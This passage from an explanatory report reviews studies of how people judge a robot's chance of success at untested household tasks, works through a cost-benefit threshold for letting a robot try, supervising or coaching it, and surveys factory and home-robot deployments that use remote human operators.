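All four kinds of information made people feel better informed, and success rates did so more than descriptions of failures. High success rates also made people more comfortable with the idea of the robot doing the task in their home, but descriptions of failures did not. The success rate explained about 26% of the variation in comfort, while the amount of information explained about 1%. This is sensible, because bad news should not reassure people just because it gives them more information.

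### Did people predict better?

Information can make people feel informed without making their predictions more accurate. Only the estimated success rate significantly improved participants' predictions of whether the robot would succeed, and people who had it were right 61.9% of the time. The researchers inferred these predictions from responses to the statement "I am confident the robot will be able to successfully perform this task". They counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as predictions of success, and every other answer, including "neutral", as a prediction of failure.

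That is a low score. The 16 success rates average 66%, so a person who ignored the box and always predicted success would expect to be right 66% of the time. Sheidlower and colleagues do not make this comparison, but anyone can calculate it from their list of tasks. The same list gives the expected score of a person who understood the estimated rate perfectly and agreed with the statement only when the rate was high enough:

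| Agrees when the estimated rate is | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Anything (always predicts success) | 66% |
| Above 50% | 76% |
| At least 75% | 70% |
| At least 80% | 67% |
| 100% | 40% |

The study counted "neutral" answers as predictions of failure, which could account for much of the poor result. Someone who saw an estimate of 60% might choose "neutral" because 60% is no reason to be confident, even though they might well have bet on success. The 61.9% is therefore weak evidence that people misunderstand success rates, though it also doesn't show that the rates made them good at predicting.

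Users rated the success rate on a related task most useful, but it did not significantly improve their predictions. The pairs of tasks may explain this. Someone who predicted success whenever the related task's rate was above 50% would be right only 49% of the time on average, about the same as chance. For example, they would have predicted success with the tea because the soup's success rate was 80%.

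Sheidlower and colleagues also raise the possibility that people were overconfident. When participants gave the highest confidence rating, the average estimated success rate was only about 76%. But this average could hardly have been much higher, since only one of the 16 tasks had a rate above 80%. If a person had given the top rating only to the eight tasks with rates of at least 80%, the average would have been 82.5%. The 76% figure is still a warning for everyday use, since a robot with that success rate fails about one time in four.

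A more serious limitation is that the robots' "estimates" were actually measured success rates, which also determined which videos participants saw. Participants therefore had much better estimates than robots can currently produce before starting a new task. With estimates made by the robots themselves, the improvement in predictions could be smaller or disappear.

### Real results or the robot's own estimate

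The researchers counted 31 written answers in which people preferred real data and 30 in which they preferred estimates. Eighteen people said they trusted the estimates and 11 were sceptical of them. Those who preferred real data tended to describe it as evidence of what the robot can do, while those who preferred estimates liked that the estimate was about the task they had asked for.

Twenty people used one kind of information to back up another, and a few of them had a numerical threshold, such as one who felt that an estimate below 70% was "iffy". Nineteen said that the value of real data depended on how similar the tasks were, and one of them would ignore results from a task that was not very similar. Judging data by task similarity is sensible but hard, since even the tasks that the researchers paired often had very different success rates.

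When asked what else they would like to know, 38 people wanted more of the same kind of information, such as results from several related tasks. Others asked about the robot's strength, dexterity and senses. Thirty-one asked about the task, including how hard it is for a robot, and 23 asked how often and in what ways the robot fails, including what it might damage. Thirteen wanted real results on the requested task. Fewer people asked how fast the robot works, how bad a failure could be and whether the robot can recover from one.

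The researchers then set up a robot arm in the lobby of a university building, where 14 people watched it put soup cans on a shelf. The robot ran a policy trained for that one task and regularly dropped cans or pushed them into the shelf. Most of these people also found all four kinds of information useful. There were no significant differences between the kinds, but a group of 14 is too small to reveal anything except large differences. These people had more practical concerns, asking about installation, cost and the space the robot would take up, and one worried about a can falling on a ceramic tile floor. Three said that a robot worth having should be about as capable as a person.

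### How trust carries over to a new task

An owner who has watched a robot for a while will have expectations about a new task before reading any display. To study how these expectations form, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, had 32 people watch a real robot do household tasks and a simulated car drive and park. In each setting, a participant saw either two successes or two failures at tasks of one type. Before and after watching, participants rated how much they trusted the robot to do three other tasks, on a scale from 1 to 7.

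People's trust carried over most to tasks of the same type. After seeing the household robot pick up objects, for instance, they trusted it to pick up a different object about as much as they trusted it to repeat what they had seen. The average difference in trust was 0.28 points for tasks of the same type and 1.78 points for tasks of another type, such as finding its way around a room.

Trust also depended on task difficulty. People who had seen the car succeed at a hard task largely trusted it with an easier one (a gap in trust of 1.25 points), but seeing it succeed at an easy task did less to make them trust it with a harder one (a gap of 2.43 points). After failures, distrust seemed to spread more readily to harder tasks than to easier ones, but that result was not statistically significant.

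Soh and colleagues then built models that predict a person's trust in a robot for any task $x$. One of them treats the person as a statistician with beliefs about the robot's abilities:

$$\tau(x) = \int P(\text{success} \mid f, x)\, p(f)\, df$$

Here $f$ is one possible pattern of abilities across all tasks, and $p(f)$ is how plausible the person finds it. After the robot succeeds with a bottle, patterns in which it is good with bottles and similar objects become more plausible, so the person also trusts it more to handle a can. The best version adds a small neural network, because people do not update their beliefs exactly as a statistician would. On household tasks it was not trained on, this version had an average error of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for a model in which trust never changes.

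The model measures the similarity between tasks from the words in their descriptions, which can produce absurd results. After a robot had found its way around some obstacles, the model predicted a trust of 0.83 that the robot could "navigate to the moon". With a better measure of similarity, a developer could use such a model to find requests where owners are likely to expect far more than the robot can do.

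People's overall trust in a robot is not enough to predict which tasks they will hand over to it. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, had 400 people decide whether to let a simulated drone choose its own target or to take control. Among the 200 who believed they were working with a robot, beliefs about its skill carried over more to a task that needed the same skill, and beliefs about its willingness to take risks carried over more to a task with similar risks. The differences were small, but both beliefs helped predict who would delegate. An owner might believe that a robot can lift a vase but doubt that it will move carefully enough.

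These studies measured people's expectations, which may be wrong. Soh and colleagues had programmed their robots to succeed or fail, so nobody could check whether people were right to trust the robots with other tasks. Reasoning from one task to similar or easier ones works well for judging other people, whose skills tend to go together, but it may work less well for a robot foundation model that usually succeeds with the soup but not the tea.

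*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) provides related evidence from language models. People saw an answer to one question and predicted whether the same respondent would get another one right. Their confidence was less clearly linked to the actual result when the respondent was a language model than when it was a human.

### Failures that people overlook

Some failures damage an owner's confidence in a robot much more than others. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot arm trying to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet $2 on the robot or on a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The rating is the score, made negative for bets on the coin, so scores range from −5 to 5. The table shows how the average score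 changed after one failure.

| What the robot did | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without grasping it | −3.4 |
| Froze before grasping the bottle | −2.5 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.7 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.7 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.2 |

The evidence for differences between the five failures is weak (p = 0.068 after correction for multiple tests), because only about 30 people saw each one. But 42% of those who saw the thermos go into the trash said the robot had succeeded.

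People have some reason to be lenient when a robot mistakenly throws away a stapler, since it has at least shown that it can pick things up. But with a robot foundation model, choosing the wrong object can be a lasting fault, as it probably was for the LIBERO models that went for the soup instead of the tomato sauce. An owner reassured by smooth movements may therefore overlook a failure that is likely to recur.

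Confidence also returned quickly. After watching the robot succeed in two more videos, 95% of all participants bet on it with a confidence of at least 3. If all success rates were equally likely beforehand, one failure and two successes would put the chance of success on the next attempt at 60%. Betting on the robot was therefore reasonable, but three attempts are little evidence that it can be left alone with something fragile.

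### What a description of failures adds

A written description can alert people to a failure they would otherwise overlook. Most participants in the study by Sheidlower and colleagues called such descriptions useful, but the descriptions did not make them more comfortable or significantly better at predicting success. The study did not measure whether the descriptions left people better prepared for a failure, so these results are not a strong argument against using descriptions. The researchers recommend that developers publish the most common failure and the worst one.

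A description borrowed from a related task can miss the main problem. When the robot was asked to move a salt shaker, its typical failure was to reach for the wrong object, as with the tea. The description from the related task mentioned only failing to grasp a carrot or knocking over the plate.

For a new request, the description has to come from another source. Atreya and colleagues had a language model write a structured report on how each policy in RoboArena performed. Such a report could list a policy's usual weaknesses, but it would not describe how the policy might handle a particular request. A world model can be more specific. In the videos from Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the policy often moved towards a familiar object when the instruction named an unfamiliar one. For example, it approached a banana when asked to put a pink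 brush in a bowl. Such videos are not always realistic, so a failure seen in one is only a possibility to watch for.

*User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (2023) cites evidence that people best identify a failure and its solution when an explanation includes the context and the robot's earlier actions. So "The lid slipped because the gripper held only its edge" is more useful than "the robot dropped the lid".

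### When people follow a bad estimate

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested what happens when a robot's estimate is useless. They asked 155 people to get a simulated robot across a map with hidden craters. Participants could let the robot drive itself or give up a little of their bonus to drive it themselves.

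In some rounds, the robot first reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants got reports based on 100 simulated runs of the route, while the others got reports that a program picked at random. None of them knew which kind they were getting.

When people had accurate reports of the robot's confidence, robots fell into craters significantly less often than when there was no report, and people took over more of the driving when the stated confidence was low. But people tended to follow the reports whether they were accurate or not, so a random "very good" would encourage someone to let the robot drive towards a crater.

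*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes a related experiment with a simulated delivery robot. Supervisors who received the robot's confidence reports completed more deliveries, apparently because they made better decisions, although they trusted the robot only slightly more.

People may learn to discount a bad estimate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) cites Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that whether people accept an AI system's answers depends more on its observed accuracy than on its stated confidence. However, a home robot's owner would learn that its estimates are bad through failed attempts, some of which could be expensive.

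The same paper describes a study in which confidence scores changed which recommendations people accepted but did not improve their decisions. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for the people, so seeing a low confidence score did not help them. But people can often do household tasks that a robot might fail. An owner who sees a low estimate for the vase can usually put it on the shelf by hand, unless they bought the robot because they cannot do such things themselves.

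### Percentages and words

Sheidlower and colleagues presented all their information as text and left other formats to future work. Research on other systems suggests that the format matters. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of chatbots, cites evidence that percentages can help people decide how far to trust an AI system but can also be hard to interpret and act on. Words are easier to read but less exact. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) summarises work by Bartneck and Moltchanova, who found that phrases such as "likely" and "almost certainly" correspond only imperfectly to numerical probabilities.

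Low numbers can also confuse people who do not know what they refer to. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), self-driving cars displayed the message "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence percentage. Twelve participants said they would trust a car more if it communicated its uncertainty, and eight said they would trust it less. One participant found the text reassuring but said that a figure such as 20% made them question what the car was doing. A robot's display should therefore make clear that its percentage is the chance of completing the whole task, not, for example, the chance that it has recognised the vase.

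*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends giving people numbers when they expect them, and otherwise using familiar concepts and suggestions they can act on. A frequency such as "about 6 times in 10" is both a number and a familiar concept.

### A display for an untested request

These findings suggest what an owner should see after asking for something new. For the vase, a display might read as follows, with invented figures:

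- The robot has never been tested on this task.
- It will probably succeed about 6 times in 10. When it gave this estimate for 50 other new tasks, it succeeded at 27.
- Closest tests: it put a mug on a shelf in 8 of 10 attempts and a bottle in 5 of 10. The vase is heavier and smoother than both.
- Most likely failure: it does not get a firm grip, and the vase stays on the table.
- Worst failure: the vase slips while the robot is lifting it, and breaks.

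The display includes both an estimate and real results because people were divided over which they preferred, and many used one to check the other. It labels each clearly because a measured success rate for a mug and an estimate for a vase are different kinds of evidence. Showing results for two related tasks is better than showing one because users can see how much the results vary. If the display gave only the mug's 80%, users could make the same mistake as in the soup and tea example.

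Stating the differences between the tasks helps the owner judge how much to rely on the earlier results. It also counteracts the tendency Soh and colleagues found for people to extend their trust to any task that looks similar. Describing the two failures tells the owner what could go wrong and how bad it could be, which participants had asked about. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) also recommends revealing the conditions under which a robot may fail, to reduce excessive trust. It proposes structured first sessions that show new owners the limits of the robot's abilities before they use it unsupervised.

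The record of past estimates is the hardest line to fill in because the developer must compare the robot's estimates with its results on many new tasks. Without this record, people may follow a meaningless number, as the participants who received random reports did. Until a developer has one, the display should leave out the estimate and say that the robot's chance of success is unknown. It should still show the closest tests and the possible failures.

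## Deciding whether to let the robot try

An owner who has estimated the robot's chance of success on a task can let it act alone, supervise it, coach it step by step, train it further, or refuse to let it try. The choice depends on that chance and on how much the owner stands to gain or lose.

### The chance of success at which an attempt pays

Suppose success is worth $B$ to the owner, compared with leaving the job undone, and failure costs $L$. If the chance of success is $p$, an attempt gains $pB - (1-p)L$ on average. This is positive when

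$$p > \frac{L}{B+L}$$

Suppose a success is worth $B = 1$. If the robot is putting a sponge in the sink and the loss from a failure is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/1.5, or about 33%. If it is putting a vase on a shelf and the loss is 20, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. A robot with a 60% chance of success at each task should try to move the sponge but not the vase.

These values vary by owner. Someone who can easily lift the vase saves only a little effort if the robot succeeds. For someone who can't reach the shelf, success might be worth 5, which would lower the threshold to 80%.

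$L$ is the average loss over the ways the robot tends to fail. If it breaks the vase in one failure out of four and otherwise leaves it on the table with no loss, $L$ is 5. With $B$ at 1, the threshold is 83%. So knowing how the robot is likely to fail can change the decision even when the success rate stays the same.

The formula also needs an accurate $p$. If the robot has succeeded in only 90% of the new tasks for which it estimated a 95% chance of success, the owner should use 90%. At that rate, an unsupervised attempt with the vase loses 1.1 on average.

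### Supervision

Supervision costs time but can prevent some of the damage. If it costs $c$ and prevents a share $k$ of the loss, a supervised attempt is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{(1-k)L + c}{B + (1-k)L}$$

Suppose watching the robot costs 0.5 and prevents 80% of the loss. The threshold for the vase then falls from 95% to 90% (4.5/5). The table shows the average gain at different chances of success. Refusing always gains 0.

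| Chance of success | Robot acts alone | Owner supervises | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −7.40 | −1.50 | Refuse |
| 85% | −2.15 | −0.25 | Refuse |
| 92% | −0.68 | 0.10 | Supervise |
| 95% | −0.05 | 0.25 | Supervise |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.45 | Let it act alone |

With the vase, supervising remains the best choice until the robot's chance of success reaches about 97%. Without the option to supervise, the threshold for leaving the robot alone would be 95%. With the sponge, supervising is never worth it, because it costs 0.5 and could save at most 0.4.

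Assuming that supervision prevents 80% of the loss is optimistic for a vase, which falls so quickly that the owner would have to stand with both hands under it to catch it. If supervision prevented only 20% of the loss, the threshold for a supervised attempt would be 97%, higher than for an unsupervised one.

### Coaching and further training

Coaching raises the chance of success itself, as it did when π0.7 loaded the air fryer. It also includes supervision, because the coach has to be there. Suppose coaching costs 0.7 in total and raises the chance of success with the vase from 60% to 95%. The average gain is 0.05, barely better than refusing. For a job where failure costs 0.5, such as loading a sweet potato, the same coaching would gain about 0.25, less than the 0.40 gained by letting the robot try alone with a 60% chance of success. Coaching is most useful when failure is moderately expensive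 and clear instructions make a large difference.

Further training demands more of the owner at the start, but the owner benefits every time the robot does the job. Kadam and Parsa note that several research teams adapted a policy to a new task with about 50 demonstrations. If each demonstration counts as a loss of 0.5 to the owner, the total loss is 25. If training brought the success rate with the vase to 98%, each unsupervised attempt would be worth 0.58 more, so the training would make up for that loss after about 43 attempts. Few people move a vase that often, but they might well fold that many loads of laundry.

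### Learning from trials

An owner who plans to use the robot for the same job repeatedly can start with a rough estimate of its success rate and update it after each attempt. The starting estimate can be the wider of the two beta distributions for published success rates, which has parameters 2.14 and 1.10. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the update method used earlier for estimates from a few trials gives an expected success rate of $(2.14 + s)/(3.24 + n)$.

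| Successes in a row | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 66% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 8 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |

Eight straight successes justify a supervised attempt with the vase. An unsupervised attempt requires 20, or 32 if the owner could supervise instead. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to reach 95% from about 20 to about 40. Most tasks would never qualify, and a task drawn at random from this distribution has only about an 8% chance of starting with 20 straight successes.

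The number of successes needed also depends on the starting distribution. After the correction for luck in small samples, its parameters are about 5.9 and 3.1. Five successes then raise the expected rate to only 78%, and reaching 95% takes 53 in a row. The corrected distribution includes fewer tasks at which the robot almost never fails, so showing that the new task is one of them takes more evidence.

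Letting a robot try a recurring job, such as a weekly chore, can be worthwhile even when a single attempt is not, because the first result helps the owner decide whether to continue. Suppose a failure does 2.5 times as much harm as a success does good, which makes the threshold 71%. With the wider distribution, the robot's expected success rate is 66%, so a one-off attempt would lose an average of 0.19, counting a success as 1. If the first attempt succeeds, the expected rate rises to 74%, and each further attempt gains about 0.09 on average. If the owner plans to stop after a failure and continue after a success, the first attempt is worthwhile when the job will come up at least four more times.

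### Why safe practice may mislead

An owner would not run 20 trials with an heirloom vase, but could test the robot with a plastic one over a cushion. The plastic vase is lighter and has a different surface, so a grip that holds it may let the heirloom slip. It may also look different in the camera images, and the cushion changes those images too. If the owner puts the plastic vase back in the same spot each time, the owner learns little about how the robot performs with the vase in other positions.

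One way to allow for this is to count each practice trial as a fraction of a real one. If a trial with the plastic vase counts as a quarter of a trial with the heirloom, 20 straight successes count as only five, and the expected success rate is 87% instead of 95%. The right fraction is a matter of judgement, unless somebody has compared practice results with real ones.

Failures in practice deserve more weight than successes. A robot that keeps dropping a plastic vase will probably drop a heavier one, so the owner has a good reason not to let it try. Success with the plastic vase mainly shows that the robot can interpret the request and reach the shelf.

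Practice does sometimes carry over well. News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026) reports that Tony Zhao, chief executive of the start-up Sunday, said its robot Memo performs almost as well elsewhere as in the company's office. But Memo had trained extensively for folding clothes, and the company had spent months testing it in employees' homes and holiday rentals. An owner practising a new request has no such test record.

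### One packaging task at a Siemens factory

Training a robot further can take far more than 50 demonstrations. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, May 2026) describes how a Siemens team tried to prepare π0.5 for a single job at a factory in Erlangen, Germany. Two robot arms had to take a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile and tuck it into a box beside the product. Nothing could stick up above the product, or the box would not close flat.

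The team first recorded about 900 demonstrations in a Siemens laboratory, on a copy of the workstation. They also simplified the job. A person would shake the bag to settle its contents and then curl it to fit the gap, but operators could not do either consistently by remote control. Shaking is also hard for a policy without memory, because it has no record of how many times it has shaken the bag. The team instead had one arm lift the bag so that gravity settled the contents, while the other pushed in anything that stuck out.

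They then had about two weeks at the factory. They fixed the bin and box in place, added lights, and collected demonstrations in three rounds:

1. They recorded 693 demonstrations with fewer bags in the bin, the contents already settled, and every bag within easy reach.
2. They recorded 199 more in which the robot might have to move a bag before it could grasp it safely.
3. They recorded 1,401 in production conditions, with dense piles and jumbled contents.

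After each round, they checked every recording by hand, removed the faulty ones and fine-tuned π0.5 on everything collected so far. They began the next round only once the policy succeeded in at least 70% of test attempts. They also recorded 242 demonstrations of recovering from mistakes such as picking up two bags. This brought the factory total to 2,535 demonstrations, or about ten hours.

For the final tests, the robot worked through bins of 30 bags, with one minute for each bag. Two of the bins matched production conditions. The success rates "did not meet expectations", as Zhu and colleagues put it. Their breakdown of the errors fits 13 failures in each of these two bins, which would be a success rate of about 57%. (The percentages would also fit 26 failures in each, but then the robot would have succeeded only 13% of the time, which is hard to square with the 70% it had to reach in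 earlier rounds.)

In 65% of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents remained on top of the product. The robot grasped more than one bag in 23% of failures, did not push the bag fully into the box in 15%, and grasped the bag badly or not at all in 15%. Some attempts included several of these errors. Many failures began with a poor camera view, which more demonstrations from the same cameras might not fix.

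At a success rate of 57%, letting the robot work alone saves money only if a badly packed box costs less than about 1.3 times what a well-packed one saves. A bad box probably costs more than that if someone has to find it and repack it.

The team's recovery practice had the same weakness as the plastic vase. An operator deliberately steered the robot into each mistake, and Zhu and colleagues warn that these staged mistakes may not match the ones the policy makes. They recommend letting the policy run until it makes a mistake and then having a person take over, so that the recordings start from the policy's own mistakes.

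Other companies report better results from keeping a person involved. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, has a human operator control its factory robot AIR at the start of every job. The robot learns from recordings of this work until it can do the job itself, typically within a month, and the operator stays available for unfamiliar situations. The company's press release says that an earlier two-armed system reached 98% reliability at handling cables for an electronics manufacturer, which had set a target of 90%, but does not describe the trials. Unlike the arrangement at Siemens, this one gives the factory useful work from the first shift, even if training takes longer than planned.

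### What sellers of home robots do with unfamiliar requests

Instead of refusing to let the robot try a chore, a household can also have a person operate it remotely. 1X's $20,000 humanoid robot, NEO, works autonomously by default, but owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through any chore it doesn't yet know, according to the company's launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025). The session is also meant to teach NEO the chore. Owners can control the robot themselves from anywhere with a phone app and a virtual reality headset (1X, *NEO* product page).

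SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes how a session works. The expert is a 1X employee in the United States who sees the home through the robot's cameras. The owner has to schedule the session and then grant the expert access by voice or phone. Rings of light on the robot's head change colour while the expert is in control. If the owner marks a room as off limits to the experts, such as a bathroom, the robot never enters it and so can't clean it.

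1X also bans some tasks. NEO isn't allowed to cook at first, and Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that it can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. A failure with a hot pan could injure someone, so $L$ is very large and the threshold is close to 100%. A ban is reasonable for such tasks because no current method could show that a robot is reliable enough at a new one.

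A robot can fail even when a person controls it. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that a person controlled NEO throughout a Wall Street Journal journalist's trial in October 2025. SMARTmania adds that the robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. An expert operator can understand an unusual request but is still limited by the robot's hands, cameras and balance. The owner of the vase should ask how often experts succeed at similar jobs before handing the vase over.

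NEO still used remote help more than a year later. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels*, from December 2026, describes it attempting laundry and other chores under the control of a person in a headset. 1X wants to reduce this dependence with a world model that would let NEO collect its own training data.

Weave Robotics uses people for much shorter periods. Its $7,999 laundry robot, Isaac 0, folds on its own until it meets a difficult garment or makes a mistake it can't fix. According to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*, a specialist then takes over for 5 to 10 seconds and hands control back. Electronics360 reports that the company uses these corrections as training data, and that Isaac 0 cannot handle large blankets or turn clothes right side out. This approach resembles the simulated experiment in which a self-estimate determined when π0.5 should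 get expert help. It suits laundry because a badly folded shirt can wait for a specialist.

Sunday instead focuses on making one chore reliable before adding others. It proposes that companies call a task a "Solve" only if they state what the robot can do, where they tested it, and how much extra training or human help it needs in each new setting. News Anyway reported in July 2026 that laundry folding was the only task Sunday considered reliable enough, though Memo was also learning to vacuum, tidy toys, fasten zips and make coffee.

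In autumn 2026, the robot Memo folded laundry in 20 homes it had never been in, with no extra training for each home. 周加琦 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reports that it folded 1,860 items in 121 sessions and worked without remote control 99.8% of the time. This is strong evidence that a robot can do a well-practised chore in unfamiliar homes, though it covers only one chore.

The 99.8% is a share of working time, which can be much higher than the success rate. Suppose a robot takes two minutes to fold a shirt and needs one five-second correction per shirt. It would work on its own 96% of the time but would never finish a shirt without help. Owners deciding whether they can leave the house need to know how many items the robot finished unaided.

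Sorting requests by whether the robot knows the chore is simple, but it ignores how bad a failure would be. "Put away the dishes" may be a known chore, but the dishes may include both plastic bowls and an inherited glass, and dropping the glass would be much worse.
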